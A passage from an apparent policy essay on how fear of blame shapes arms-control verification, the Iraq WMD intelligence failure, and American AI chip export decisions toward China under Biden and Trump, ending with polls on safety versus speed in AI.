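A senator who demands better verification may want protection from cheating, more concessions in exchange for a vote, or a respectable reason to say no. The senator's response once the demand is met offers a clue to the motive. John Glenn, a Democrat who worried about the lost monitoring posts in Iran, said he would support SALT II if the government resolved his doubts about verification. Nunn openly said what he wanted in exchange for his vote. Goldwater remained opposed even after his doubts about verification went away.

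Even so, a senator can sincerely have several objections and raise the next one when someone answers the first. Votes alone don't reveal a senator's motive either. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a senator who wants to deny the other party's president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such wish.

Miller observed in 1984 that satellites had made verification far easier than anyone expected in 1961, but domestic politics still blocked agreements. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only 7% of Republicans in favour. Monitoring could not have changed the votes of senators who opposed limits on American testing in principle.

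### After a violation comes to light

The strategist Fred Iklé thought the debate over inspection neglected a question he posed in a 1961 article, "after detection—what?" He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a cheat only if the consequences of being caught would outweigh the gains.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's argument that a country that cheats loses nothing by trying if the injured country merely restores the military position it would have had without a treaty. To deter cheating, the injured country must be ready to go further, which means paying for more weapons and risking a faster arms race. A leader who promises to respond to violations is therefore also asking voters to accept that expense and risk.

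The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly warned that the ability to detect violations of SALT II would matter little without the will to pursue them. Under SALT I, the Soviets had stopped expanding their concealment after the United States pressed them about it. But the committee found that some intelligence about possible violations did not, for a time, reach officials who needed it. Senator Jake Garn went further, titling a 1979 lecture *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. The committee's finding doesn't prove a deliberate cover-up, but a government that has staked its reputation on a treaty has a motive to play down evidence of cheating.

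The INF treaty later showed how blame can be assigned when a rival does cheat. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. Obama tried to resolve the dispute within the treaty, as NPR's *6 questions about an arms control treaty on the rocks* (2018) describes, but Russia kept the missile. In October 2018, Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.

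Trump blamed Obama as well as Russia. "I don't know why President Obama didn't negotiate or pull out," he said, as quoted in The Week's *Trump says U.S. will exit Reagan-era nuclear treaty with Russia*. He did not fault Reagan, who had signed the treaty. It had eliminated thousands of missiles, and a different government in Moscow broke it long after Reagan left office. Obama was easier to blame because he had known about the cheating and kept the United States in the treaty.

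Trump also had partisan reasons to criticise Obama and spare a Republican hero, and his remarks don't show that voters agreed with him. His response, withdrawing from the treaty, was the kind that Iklé had thought too weak to deter cheating. It freed the United States to build the same missiles, but by itself it left Russia no worse off than if there had never been a treaty.

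## The September 11 attacks and the Iraq weapons estimate

The United States was right when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it had earlier been wrong about Iraq's weapons. It invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely because its leaders believed Iraq was hiding weapons that it had agreed to give up under United Nations demands after losing the Gulf War of 1991. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

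Critics were already attacking the same agencies for the opposite mistake, failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda had promised nothing, so the agencies had missed a threat rather than a broken agreement. Iraq was too weak to race anyone, but it is a closer parallel to needless racing than the missile gap was, because the United States took drastic action against a rival it wrongly believed to be cheating.

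### What the inquiries told analysts to do

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. U.S. intelligence agencies had written some very good papers on particular aspects of al-Qaeda, but their last joint estimate of the terrorist threat before the attacks, from 1997, mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda.

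The agencies had developed a method for guarding against surprise attack after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would reveal each plan, collect intelligence on those signs, and propose defences. Nobody applied the method to hijacked aircraft. The commission believed that anyone who did would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda needed a suicide pilot able to fly a large jet, which would have made flight training a sign to watch for. In August 2001, CIA leaders received a briefing on a suspicious flight student in Minnesota, headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings they gave.

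The 9/11 Commission wanted the agencies to make this kind of imagination routine. It also recommended that they share information more widely and answer to a single national intelligence director.

President George W. Bush appointed another commission to examine intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had judged that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and mobile factories for biological weapons. One of their few correct judgements was that some Iraqi missiles could fly farther than the 150 kilometres the United Nations allowed.

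The agencies had very little good information about Iraq, so analysts relied on assumptions drawn from its past behaviour. The WMD Commission thought those assumptions reasonable, but found that analysts had stopped questioning them and had not told policymakers how weak the evidence was. A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in July 2004. According to PBS (2004), the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, blamed "collective group think".

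The WMD Commission told analysts to admit what they didn't know, and told policymakers to question analysts sharply and accept uncertain answers. This advice is compatible with the 9/11 Commission's, since an analyst can imagine many possible threats and still report that there is little evidence for most of them. But an analyst who mainly wants to avoid blame could simply learn to warn more after a missed threat and less after a false alarm.

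### Accountability ping-pong

Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. That produces more false alarms, and the agency gets a reputation for crying wolf. It then demands stronger evidence before issuing warnings, until it misses another threat.

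The table shows why this does so little good. It assumes 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases that look suspicious. The evidence of a threat is stronger on average for the real threats, by one standard deviation in the first three rows and by two in the last, but the two groups overlap.

| When the agency warns | Threats missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the evidence favours a threat | 31 | 31 | 62 |
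| More readily, after blame for a missed threat | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Less readily, after blame for a false alarm | 69 | 7 | 76 |
| Whenever the evidence favours a threat, with better evidence | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Blame moves the agency between the second and third rows but not to the fourth. Warning more readily can still reduce total harm. If a missed threat does four times the harm of a false alarm, the total is 155 in the first row and 97 in the second. But under ping-pong, the agency's choice depends on which error it was last blamed for, when it should depend on the harm each error does.

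Iraq is good evidence of a swing toward alarm among American intelligence analysts. The 1991 war revealed that American agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and overlooked some of its chemical weapons sites. The WMD Commission found that this shook analysts, who became determined not to repeat the mistake, and that the September 11 attacks then reinforced the lesson.

Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry, described a similar pattern among British analysts in a statement that appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). British estimates of Iraq's capabilities fell until about 1995. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law then defected, prompting Iraq to admit to concealed programmes, and British suspicions grew again. Butler concluded that past underestimates had too much influence on later judgements. His report,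 in a passage quoted by Global Policy Forum, warned of an "over-reaction to previous errors" that risked turning worst-case estimates into the accepted view.

But blame was only one influence on these analysts. They had learned that Iraq had deceived them in the past, which was a good reason to suspect it was doing so again, and Saddam kept obstructing inspectors. The September 11 attacks can't be the main cause either, because the agencies had assumed throughout the 1990s that Iraq was hiding weapons. The inquiries document only the shift toward alarm, because they reported too soon after the invasion to show whether analysts then became too reluctant to warn.

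The analysts' treatment of new evidence looks most like a bias. They accepted dubious reports that fitted their theory and explained away reports that didn't. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had found very little by early 2003. Butler was surprised that nobody in Britain had then reassessed the intelligence.

### Keeping the odds apart from the stakes

A warning usually combines two judgements, how likely an event is and how bad it would be to overlook it. Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to judge only the likelihood and leave the second judgement to elected leaders. They give the example of Vice President Dick Cheney, who reportedly considered even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon too high to tolerate. By the threshold formula for accepting a deal, someone who acts on a 1% risk is treating a missed threat as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.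 Voters can debate that weighting if a leader states it openly, but not if an analyst quietly raises the 1% to 30% to make sure someone acts.

An analyst who combines the two judgements can also count the same fear twice. Suppose a leader thinks being cheated would do four times the harm of needless racing, and so accepts a deal only if the chance of cheating is below 20%. An analyst puts the chance at 15% but reports 30% because being cheated would be so much worse. The leader then refuses a deal he would have accepted at 15%, because both his threshold and the analyst's report allow for the greater harm.

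To discourage this, Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities, which are then scored against events. The basic score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so an analyst who habitually exaggerates threats will end up with a poor record. Political leaders could also ask for a version that penalises missed threats more heavily, but they would have to choose the weights themselves.

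Tetlock and Mellers point out that hardly any politicians could admit to accepting some risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city, but that accepting no risk would require endless false alarms. Politicians are safer leaving the acceptable level of risk vague and blaming the intelligence agency afterwards. Agencies benefit from vagueness too, because nobody can prove an analyst wrong for writing that something "could" happen.

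The method is also harder to use on a rival's intentions than on a single event. Tetlock and Mellers describe a dispute between analysts who think China wants to expand and analysts who think it is mainly defending itself. Each camp can explain away almost anything China does, so Tetlock and Mellers propose that both state in advance what would change their minds. If China's navy then behaved more aggressively in the South China Sea than the analysts who see China as defensive had expected, they might have to cut their confidence in that view from 90% to 75%. This modest change implies that the aggressive behaviour is three times as likely if the other camp is right, and most of the disagreement would remain.

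Some former officials doubt that so much measurement would help. Lowenthal and Marks (2015), in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, suggest that analysis may already be about as good as it can be. They cite a review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA, who found that American intelligence called events correctly about three times out of four. They would rather Congress and the public tolerate some errors, because analysts who fear public attack won't take intellectual risks.

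Lowenthal and Marks agree with Tetlock and Mellers that blame does damage, but a success rate of three in four can't show whether analysis could improve. An analyst who always forecasts a dry summer day in Phoenix will nearly always be right, so a success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

### Judging analysts by method or by results

Long after the Iraq weapons estimate had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the WMD Commission he would still give it an "A". The commission took him to mean that the estimate met the agencies' own standards for analysis, and said this was the problem.

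The drafter was judging the estimate by what researchers call process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a conclusion, rather than outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it was right. American intelligence agencies leaned toward process. A 2007 directive required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also called for accurate judgements, with the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish.

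Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each approach. Analysts can't control world events, so it may be unfair to punish them for a surprise, and those who fear punishment may stick to the consensus because they can't all be fired. People also manipulate results. The food company Heinz once paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so some of them changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An analyst could manipulate results by adding easy questions to the list.

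But following a process can become a ritual that mainly protects the organisation. Judging people by their results gives some hope to a dissenter whose colleagues dislike his methods or conclusions, because he can still turn out to be right.

A research team that included both psychologists compared the two approaches in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The researchers gave them about 90 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

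In the process condition, half of a forecaster's score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. Only accuracy counted in the outcome condition, while accuracy and process counted equally in the hybrid condition. The researchers scored accuracy by squared error, as in Friedman's survey of officials, but added up the errors for every possible answer, so answering "50%" to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

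| Judged on | Error of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for results were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and their lead was larger on later tournament questions. The difference between scores of 0.28 and 0.33 is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 63% probability and a 59% probability. The gap was even smaller among individual forecasters, and on one of two measures it was not statistically significant. A separate group who answered to nobody scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them differently, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether accountability helps.

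People in the process condition wrote the most persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts improved them by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A leader who hears several advisers might therefore give too much weight to those who explain themselves best.

Outcome accountability had more favorable conditions in the tournament than it would have in foreign policy. Forecasters learned the answers within months, and the scoring treated missed events and false alarms alike. Nobody lost a job over a single bad forecast, so the tournament tested accountability for accuracy over many questions rather than punishment by critics for one disaster. It also could not score forecasts about the effects of an agreement that nobody signed.

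### What the error cost politicians

The official inquiries mostly spared political leaders. Bush had not authorised the WMD Commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgement, though it said analysts worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism. Butler called the British misjudgement over publishing the intelligence a collective one. He asked that John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee responsible, keep his promotion to head of the foreign intelligence service, and Scarlett did.

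Many people in the United States shared responsibility for the war. Congress authorised it in October 2002, and 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted in favour. At the time, the political danger seemed to be looking weak. Max Cleland, a Democratic senator from Georgia, voted for the war but lost his seat a month later, after an advertisement attacked his record on homeland security and showed pictures of bin Laden and Saddam.

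By the November 2004 presidential election, the public knew that the weapons did not exist. The American team searching Iraq had reported in October that there were no stockpiles. Bush still won re-election with just under 51% of the vote, and Republicans gained seats in both houses of Congress. His opponent, John Kerry, had voted to authorise the war, which made it awkward for him to attack Bush for starting it.

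By the congressional elections of 2006, more than 2,800 American troops had died in Iraq, and violence between Iraqi factions was out of control. This time Democrats won both houses, and the next day Bush announced the departure of Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary. Scandals had also hurt the Republicans, but the war was a central issue.

The punishment did not closely match senators' positions on the war. Lincoln Chafee, the only Republican senator who had voted against the war, lost his seat. Joe Lieberman, a Democrat who strongly supported it, lost his party's primary but kept his seat by running as an independent.

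The war helped Barack Obama win the presidency in 2008. He had opposed the invasion from the start, and he used this against Hillary Clinton, who had voted to authorise it, in a close contest for the Democratic nomination. He then defeated John McCain, a leading supporter of the war, though a financial crisis had by then become the main issue. That year the Senate committee published its findings on how the government had used the intelligence. According to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Senator Jay Rockefeller said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

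The careers of those involved often survived. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, resigned in 2004, citing personal reasons, and Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, became secretary of state. Obama chose Joe Biden, who had voted for the war, as his vice president and made Clinton his secretary of state. Biden and Clinton each later won the Democratic nomination for president.

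Even so, Iraq is the strongest evidence against the idea that voters always forgive hawkish errors more readily than dovish ones. Bush's approval rating rose to about 90% in the weeks after September 11, although his government had missed the threat. The false alarm over Iraq eventually helped his party lose Congress and gave Obama an advantage over rivals who had supported the war. If voters always punished politicians more for missing threats than for exaggerating them, September 11 should have hurt Bush and his party more than Iraq did.

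This doesn't prove that the usual blame asymmetry is reversed. An attack from abroad tends to unite people behind their president, and Bush had been in office for less than eight months. The Iraq war also did enormous harm, some of it because of how the United States ran the occupation, so heavy punishment may have been proportionate.

Defenders of the original claim can also reply that voters punished Bush for the war's toll, not for the mistake that led to it. The timing supports them, because the mistake was public knowledge before the 2004 election, and the biggest change between then and 2006 was the rise in the number of dead. Kennedy's mistake about the missile gap became public even faster, but it started no war and did him little political harm. If the occupation of Iraq had been short, with few deaths and little expense, voters might have forgiven Bush too.

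If an AI race were needless, that might never become clear. Much of its cost would be money spread over many years, and even a disaster might not reveal the mistake. The invasion of Iraq exposed the error in the weapons estimate because it let American investigators search the whole country. A government that races China in AI will not get to search Chinese laboratories afterwards. Even in Iraq, where the error was so plain, the worst of the punishment came four years after Congress voted for the war, when Bush had already won his last election.

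## American AI policy toward China under two presidents, 2022 to 2026

The United States can influence what equipment Chinese AI laboratories get, though it can't search the laboratories themselves. Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since 2022, American presidents have competed with China in AI largely through export controls, the rules on which technologies companies may sell abroad. Joe Biden tightened these rules repeatedly. Donald Trump, who had started a trade war with China in his first term and was the better-known hawk, let Nvidia sell China more powerful chips than Biden had allowed.

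Selling chips to China gives a rival something valuable, and the rival can cheat by breaking the conditions of the sale. It differs from accepting restraint because the United States keeps building its own AI systems as fast as before. The two presidents' records can therefore show whether fear of looking weak stops a president from making concessions to China, but they are weaker evidence of whether a president would accept limits on American AI.

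### Biden's controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the government banned those too. Nvidia then produced the H20, which stayed within the new limits. In December 2024 the government restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it set limits on chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The Trump administration dropped the January rule in May 2025.

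The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed thirty-three former officials for a study of Biden's China strategy. They recalled early intelligence briefings that left them worried that the United States could fall behind China technologically by 2030 and even lose a war to it before then. Biden's outlook added to the alarm. One senior official said Biden had grown up in the Cold War and believed that America had to "stand up and fight against other countries".

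Domestic politics also encouraged tighter controls. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 48% to 79%. Biden campaigned in 2020 on the need to "get tough with China", and China's apparent success against COVID-19 gave him a way to attack Trump. Fear of China and fear of voters would each have led a president to tighten the controls, so the controls alone don't show which mattered more. Former officials may also prefer to remember acting on intelligence rather than polls, and the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that its interviewees may have flattered themselves.

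Officials spoke more openly about appearances when describing the Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Biden and his defence secretary wanted to shoot it down over Montana, but military commanders warned that falling debris could hurt someone. Biden waited until the balloon was over the Atlantic, which meant three more days of news coverage while Republicans accused him of weakness. One senior official called this a "nightmare" because it made the government "look like we were spending a week not defending our airspace".

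To protect people on the ground, Biden waited several days before having the Chinese balloon shot down, even though the delay made him look weak. Fear for his image therefore did not decide the timing, but it may have had more influence on diplomacy. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon, although anger at the intrusion could also explain that decision.

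China's leaders may have similar worries, even without elections. The Pentagon struggled for years to restart talks with the Chinese military. One theory in the Carnegie study is that Chinese officers feared their leaders would look weak or ineffective if Washington ignored what the officers said. American forces were also building up near China's coast at the time, which gave the officers another reason to refuse talks.

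### The Geneva talks and the nuclear accord

Relations improved after Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, near San Francisco in November 2023, and the two agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They reached no agreement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

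Biden was willing to let voters see his officials negotiating with China while he was still running for re-election. But he conceded nothing at the meeting, so critics had little to attack.

In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had by then withdrawn from the presidential race and his party had lost the election, so he no longer had to worry about voters. The timing fits the idea that leaders compromise more readily when nobody can punish them for it. But the agreement required very little, so a president facing an election might well have signed it too. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear strategy, and the accord included no inspections and no limit on either side's AI capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a "modest victory".

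### Trump's chip sales

Trump began by tightening the controls. His administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

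In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% payment to the government. A rule published in January 2026 put this into effect. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but now they would judge each application separately and impose extra security conditions, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell.

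The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two Chinese technology companies that the Defense Department has linked to China's military. But the department added some of the approved buyers to its list of such companies only after their licences were approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

Far fewer chips reached China than the US had approved. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the third quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than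 a tenth of the number approved by May. In November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the chips to China.

Trump kept the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced line of chips. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials issued guidance in June 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. Officials also worried about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China, which the company denies.

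Caputo and Curi (2026), citing six anonymous sources in *Scoop*, reported that Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the restrictions "will start a trade war with China". The sources also said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delays, which a department spokesperson denied.

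On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that foreign data centres would have to identify their end users. The department also restricted seven Asian companies that month, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

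Trump did not turn against the legal sales. On 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Trump also pressed Nvidia to take Huang back, which it did on 23 November. On 1 December Trump suggested he might let China buy Blackwells once newer chips had made them obsolete (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*).

### What the sales cost Trump

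The first criticism came from Democrats, with Senator Elizabeth Warren calling Huang's return reckless (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, linked Trump's handling of the affair to the $25 million Nvidia had given towards his new White House ballroom. Senator Chris Coons promised an investigation.

Criticism from Trump's own party was more unusual. Representative Mark Alford accused him of putting profits ahead of national security, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker warns Trump's high-stakes rescue will 'come back to bite us'* (2026). A committee chaired by a Republican, Brian Mast, released the figures on chip approvals. On 3 December another Republican, Tim Scott, opened a Senate hearing by warning that national security was still in danger. Huang told the senators he now believed smugglers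 were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

These critics mostly accused Trump and his officials of greed, secrecy or poor enforcement, rather than of naive faith in China. A reputation as a hawk protects a leader well against the charge of naivety, but not much against the charge that he sold China chips for the money while knowing it was dangerous.

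Republicans had just lost badly in the midterm elections of 3 November. ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Don Bacon called it "the worst election we've had since Watergate" and blamed his party for acting as a "rubber stamp". Bacon was explaining why Republicans had become bolder, and did not claim that chip sales had lost them the election. Voters knew that Trump had allowed the sales, but the licence figures, the reports of Lutnick's delays and Huang's resignation all came after the vote.

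Trump can't run for president again, so the main risk to him may be losing control over policy. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects more questions about chip sales in 2027. But Congress had not stopped Trump by early December. Michael McCaul, a Republican who had warned against the licences a year earlier, acknowledged that his bill on export controls had not passed the Senate. Reuters' *Trump Backs Nvidia's Jensen Huang Despite Bipartisan Grilling* (2026) reported that Trump stood by Huang the day after the hearing and said he had told Republicans to question Huang as they saw fit.

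### Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive

Two presidents could reach opposite decisions on chips without either being biased or afraid of blame, if one expected powerful AI much sooner than the other. Let q be the chance that it arrives while the chips are still useful, H the harm to the United States if China has them when it does, and S the gain from selling. Selling is then the better choice when

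q × H < S.

The table uses invented values, with S set at 10.

| The president's outlook | Chance that powerful AI arrives in time | Harm or blame | Expected cost of selling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is close | 40% | 100 | 40 | Refuse |
| Powerful AI is distant | 5% | 100 | 5 | Sell |
| Powerful AI is distant, but blame would be severe | 5% | 400 | 20 | Refuse |

The presidents in the first and last rows both refuse, so Biden's controls can't show whether he expected powerful AI soon or feared blame. Trump's decision is more informative because it shows that whatever blame he expected did not outweigh what he hoped to gain.

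The two administrations held different beliefs about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior Biden officials grew worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Many people in policy circles thought that AGI was imminent and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. By contrast, the Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful, distracting and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led Trump's AI policy, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips.

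Beliefs about AGI explain Biden's later rules better than his first one. He announced the first rule a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the alarm among his senior officials came after that. But some of the people behind the first rule had been thinking about advanced AI for longer. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford.

### Companies that sold the race

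Companies had their own reasons to tell Washington that it was in a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir also warned of falling behind China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large government contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of those opponents, paid for a website against the bill.

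The pitch may sometimes have been cynical. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Transformer argues that the story also misrepresents China. The Chinese government's main AI plan, called AI+, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, which a serious national effort to build AGI would require. But public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies spend less than American ones partly because they can't get enough chips, so their lower spending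 is weak evidence of what they want.

The lobbying account shows clearly who promoted the race story and what they stood to gain, but it offers less evidence that they changed any official's mind. Many officials had already decided that China was a threat, and companies drew opposite conclusions from the same story. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for tighter controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The race story therefore can't by itself explain why one president restricted chip sales and the other allowed them. The two administrations may have chosen differently because they listened to different people.

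Some of the influence on Biden came from research groups rather than companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that appear to have shaped his administration's thinking on AI. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Claiming that countries are in an AI race can make a race more likely, even if the claim is false. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai when Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan came out. The plan opened by stating that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things much harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. American hawks could then cite China's failure to adopt such rules as proof that it was racing.

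### Trade and the fear of retaliation

Trade gave Trump a strong reason to go easy on China. The two countries had a fragile truce, and he was about to meet Xi for the third time that year when the new remote-access rule came out. When asked about Lutnick's delays, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said he understood both sides, and that "we're having a very good relationship with China right now."

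Investors also gave Trump a reason to support Huang. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion on the day Huang returned, and PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) points out that Trump had staked the country's economic growth on AI. But this explains his support for Huang better than his support for chip sales to China, since Nvidia's value rose after it had stopped shipping the H200.

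The trade dispute also shows that confrontation can lead to blame as quickly as a failed concession can. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for motors, electronics and weapons. If new chip controls provoked China to do so again, factories could run short within weeks, and the cause would be obvious. When a rival can retaliate at once, some of the harm from needless racing becomes visible. Lutnick's warning about a trade war suggests that fear of blame can also favour conciliation.

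### How much reputation explains

The contrast between the two presidents fits the hawk's advantage. Biden, whose party is more exposed to charges of weakness, tightened the controls, while Trump relaxed them. Biden also campaigned on being tough, as Schultz's model would predict. For most of 2026, Trump faced little backlash over the sales within his own party.

But party loyalty may have protected Trump as much as his reputation did. Bacon's remark about a rubber stamp suggests that many Republicans deferred to Trump on most things, and they might have deferred to a less hawkish Republican too. The hawk's advantage also depends on people assuming that he has a good reason for his concession, and some of Trump's critics in Congress thought his reason was money. Separating the effect of reputation from that of party would require a case in which a Democratic president sold the same chips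 under the same conditions.

The two presidents also differed in what they believed about AI, whom they listened to and how much Chinese retaliation they had to fear. Biden himself was fairly hawkish. With only two presidents and at least four plausible causes, nobody can say how much of the contrast came from fear of blame.

Trump's record rules out the strongest version of the claim, that fear of looking weak constrains every American leader. He allowed sales of powerful chips to China over the objections of hawks in both parties, and kept defending the policy after it became an embarrassment. But he never offered to limit American AI in return for limits on China's, and his Action Plan called for the opposite. Some of his officials defended the sales as a way to win the AI race by keeping China dependent on American technology.

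## American voters on racing China in AI

No president has yet made a deal with China that limits how capable American AI may become, so no election shows how voters would treat one who did. Polls are the nearest substitute, and in most of them Americans prefer caution to speed. That seems to leave a president free to accept such limits, though even voters who want caution may not forgive a president who trusted China and was wrong.

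### Polls that set safety against speed

Three polls made voters choose between the two. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran together. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) described a poll by the polling company Change Research. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* covered the third poll, which separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't.

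| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful: 8 in 10; rapid: 2 in 10 |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
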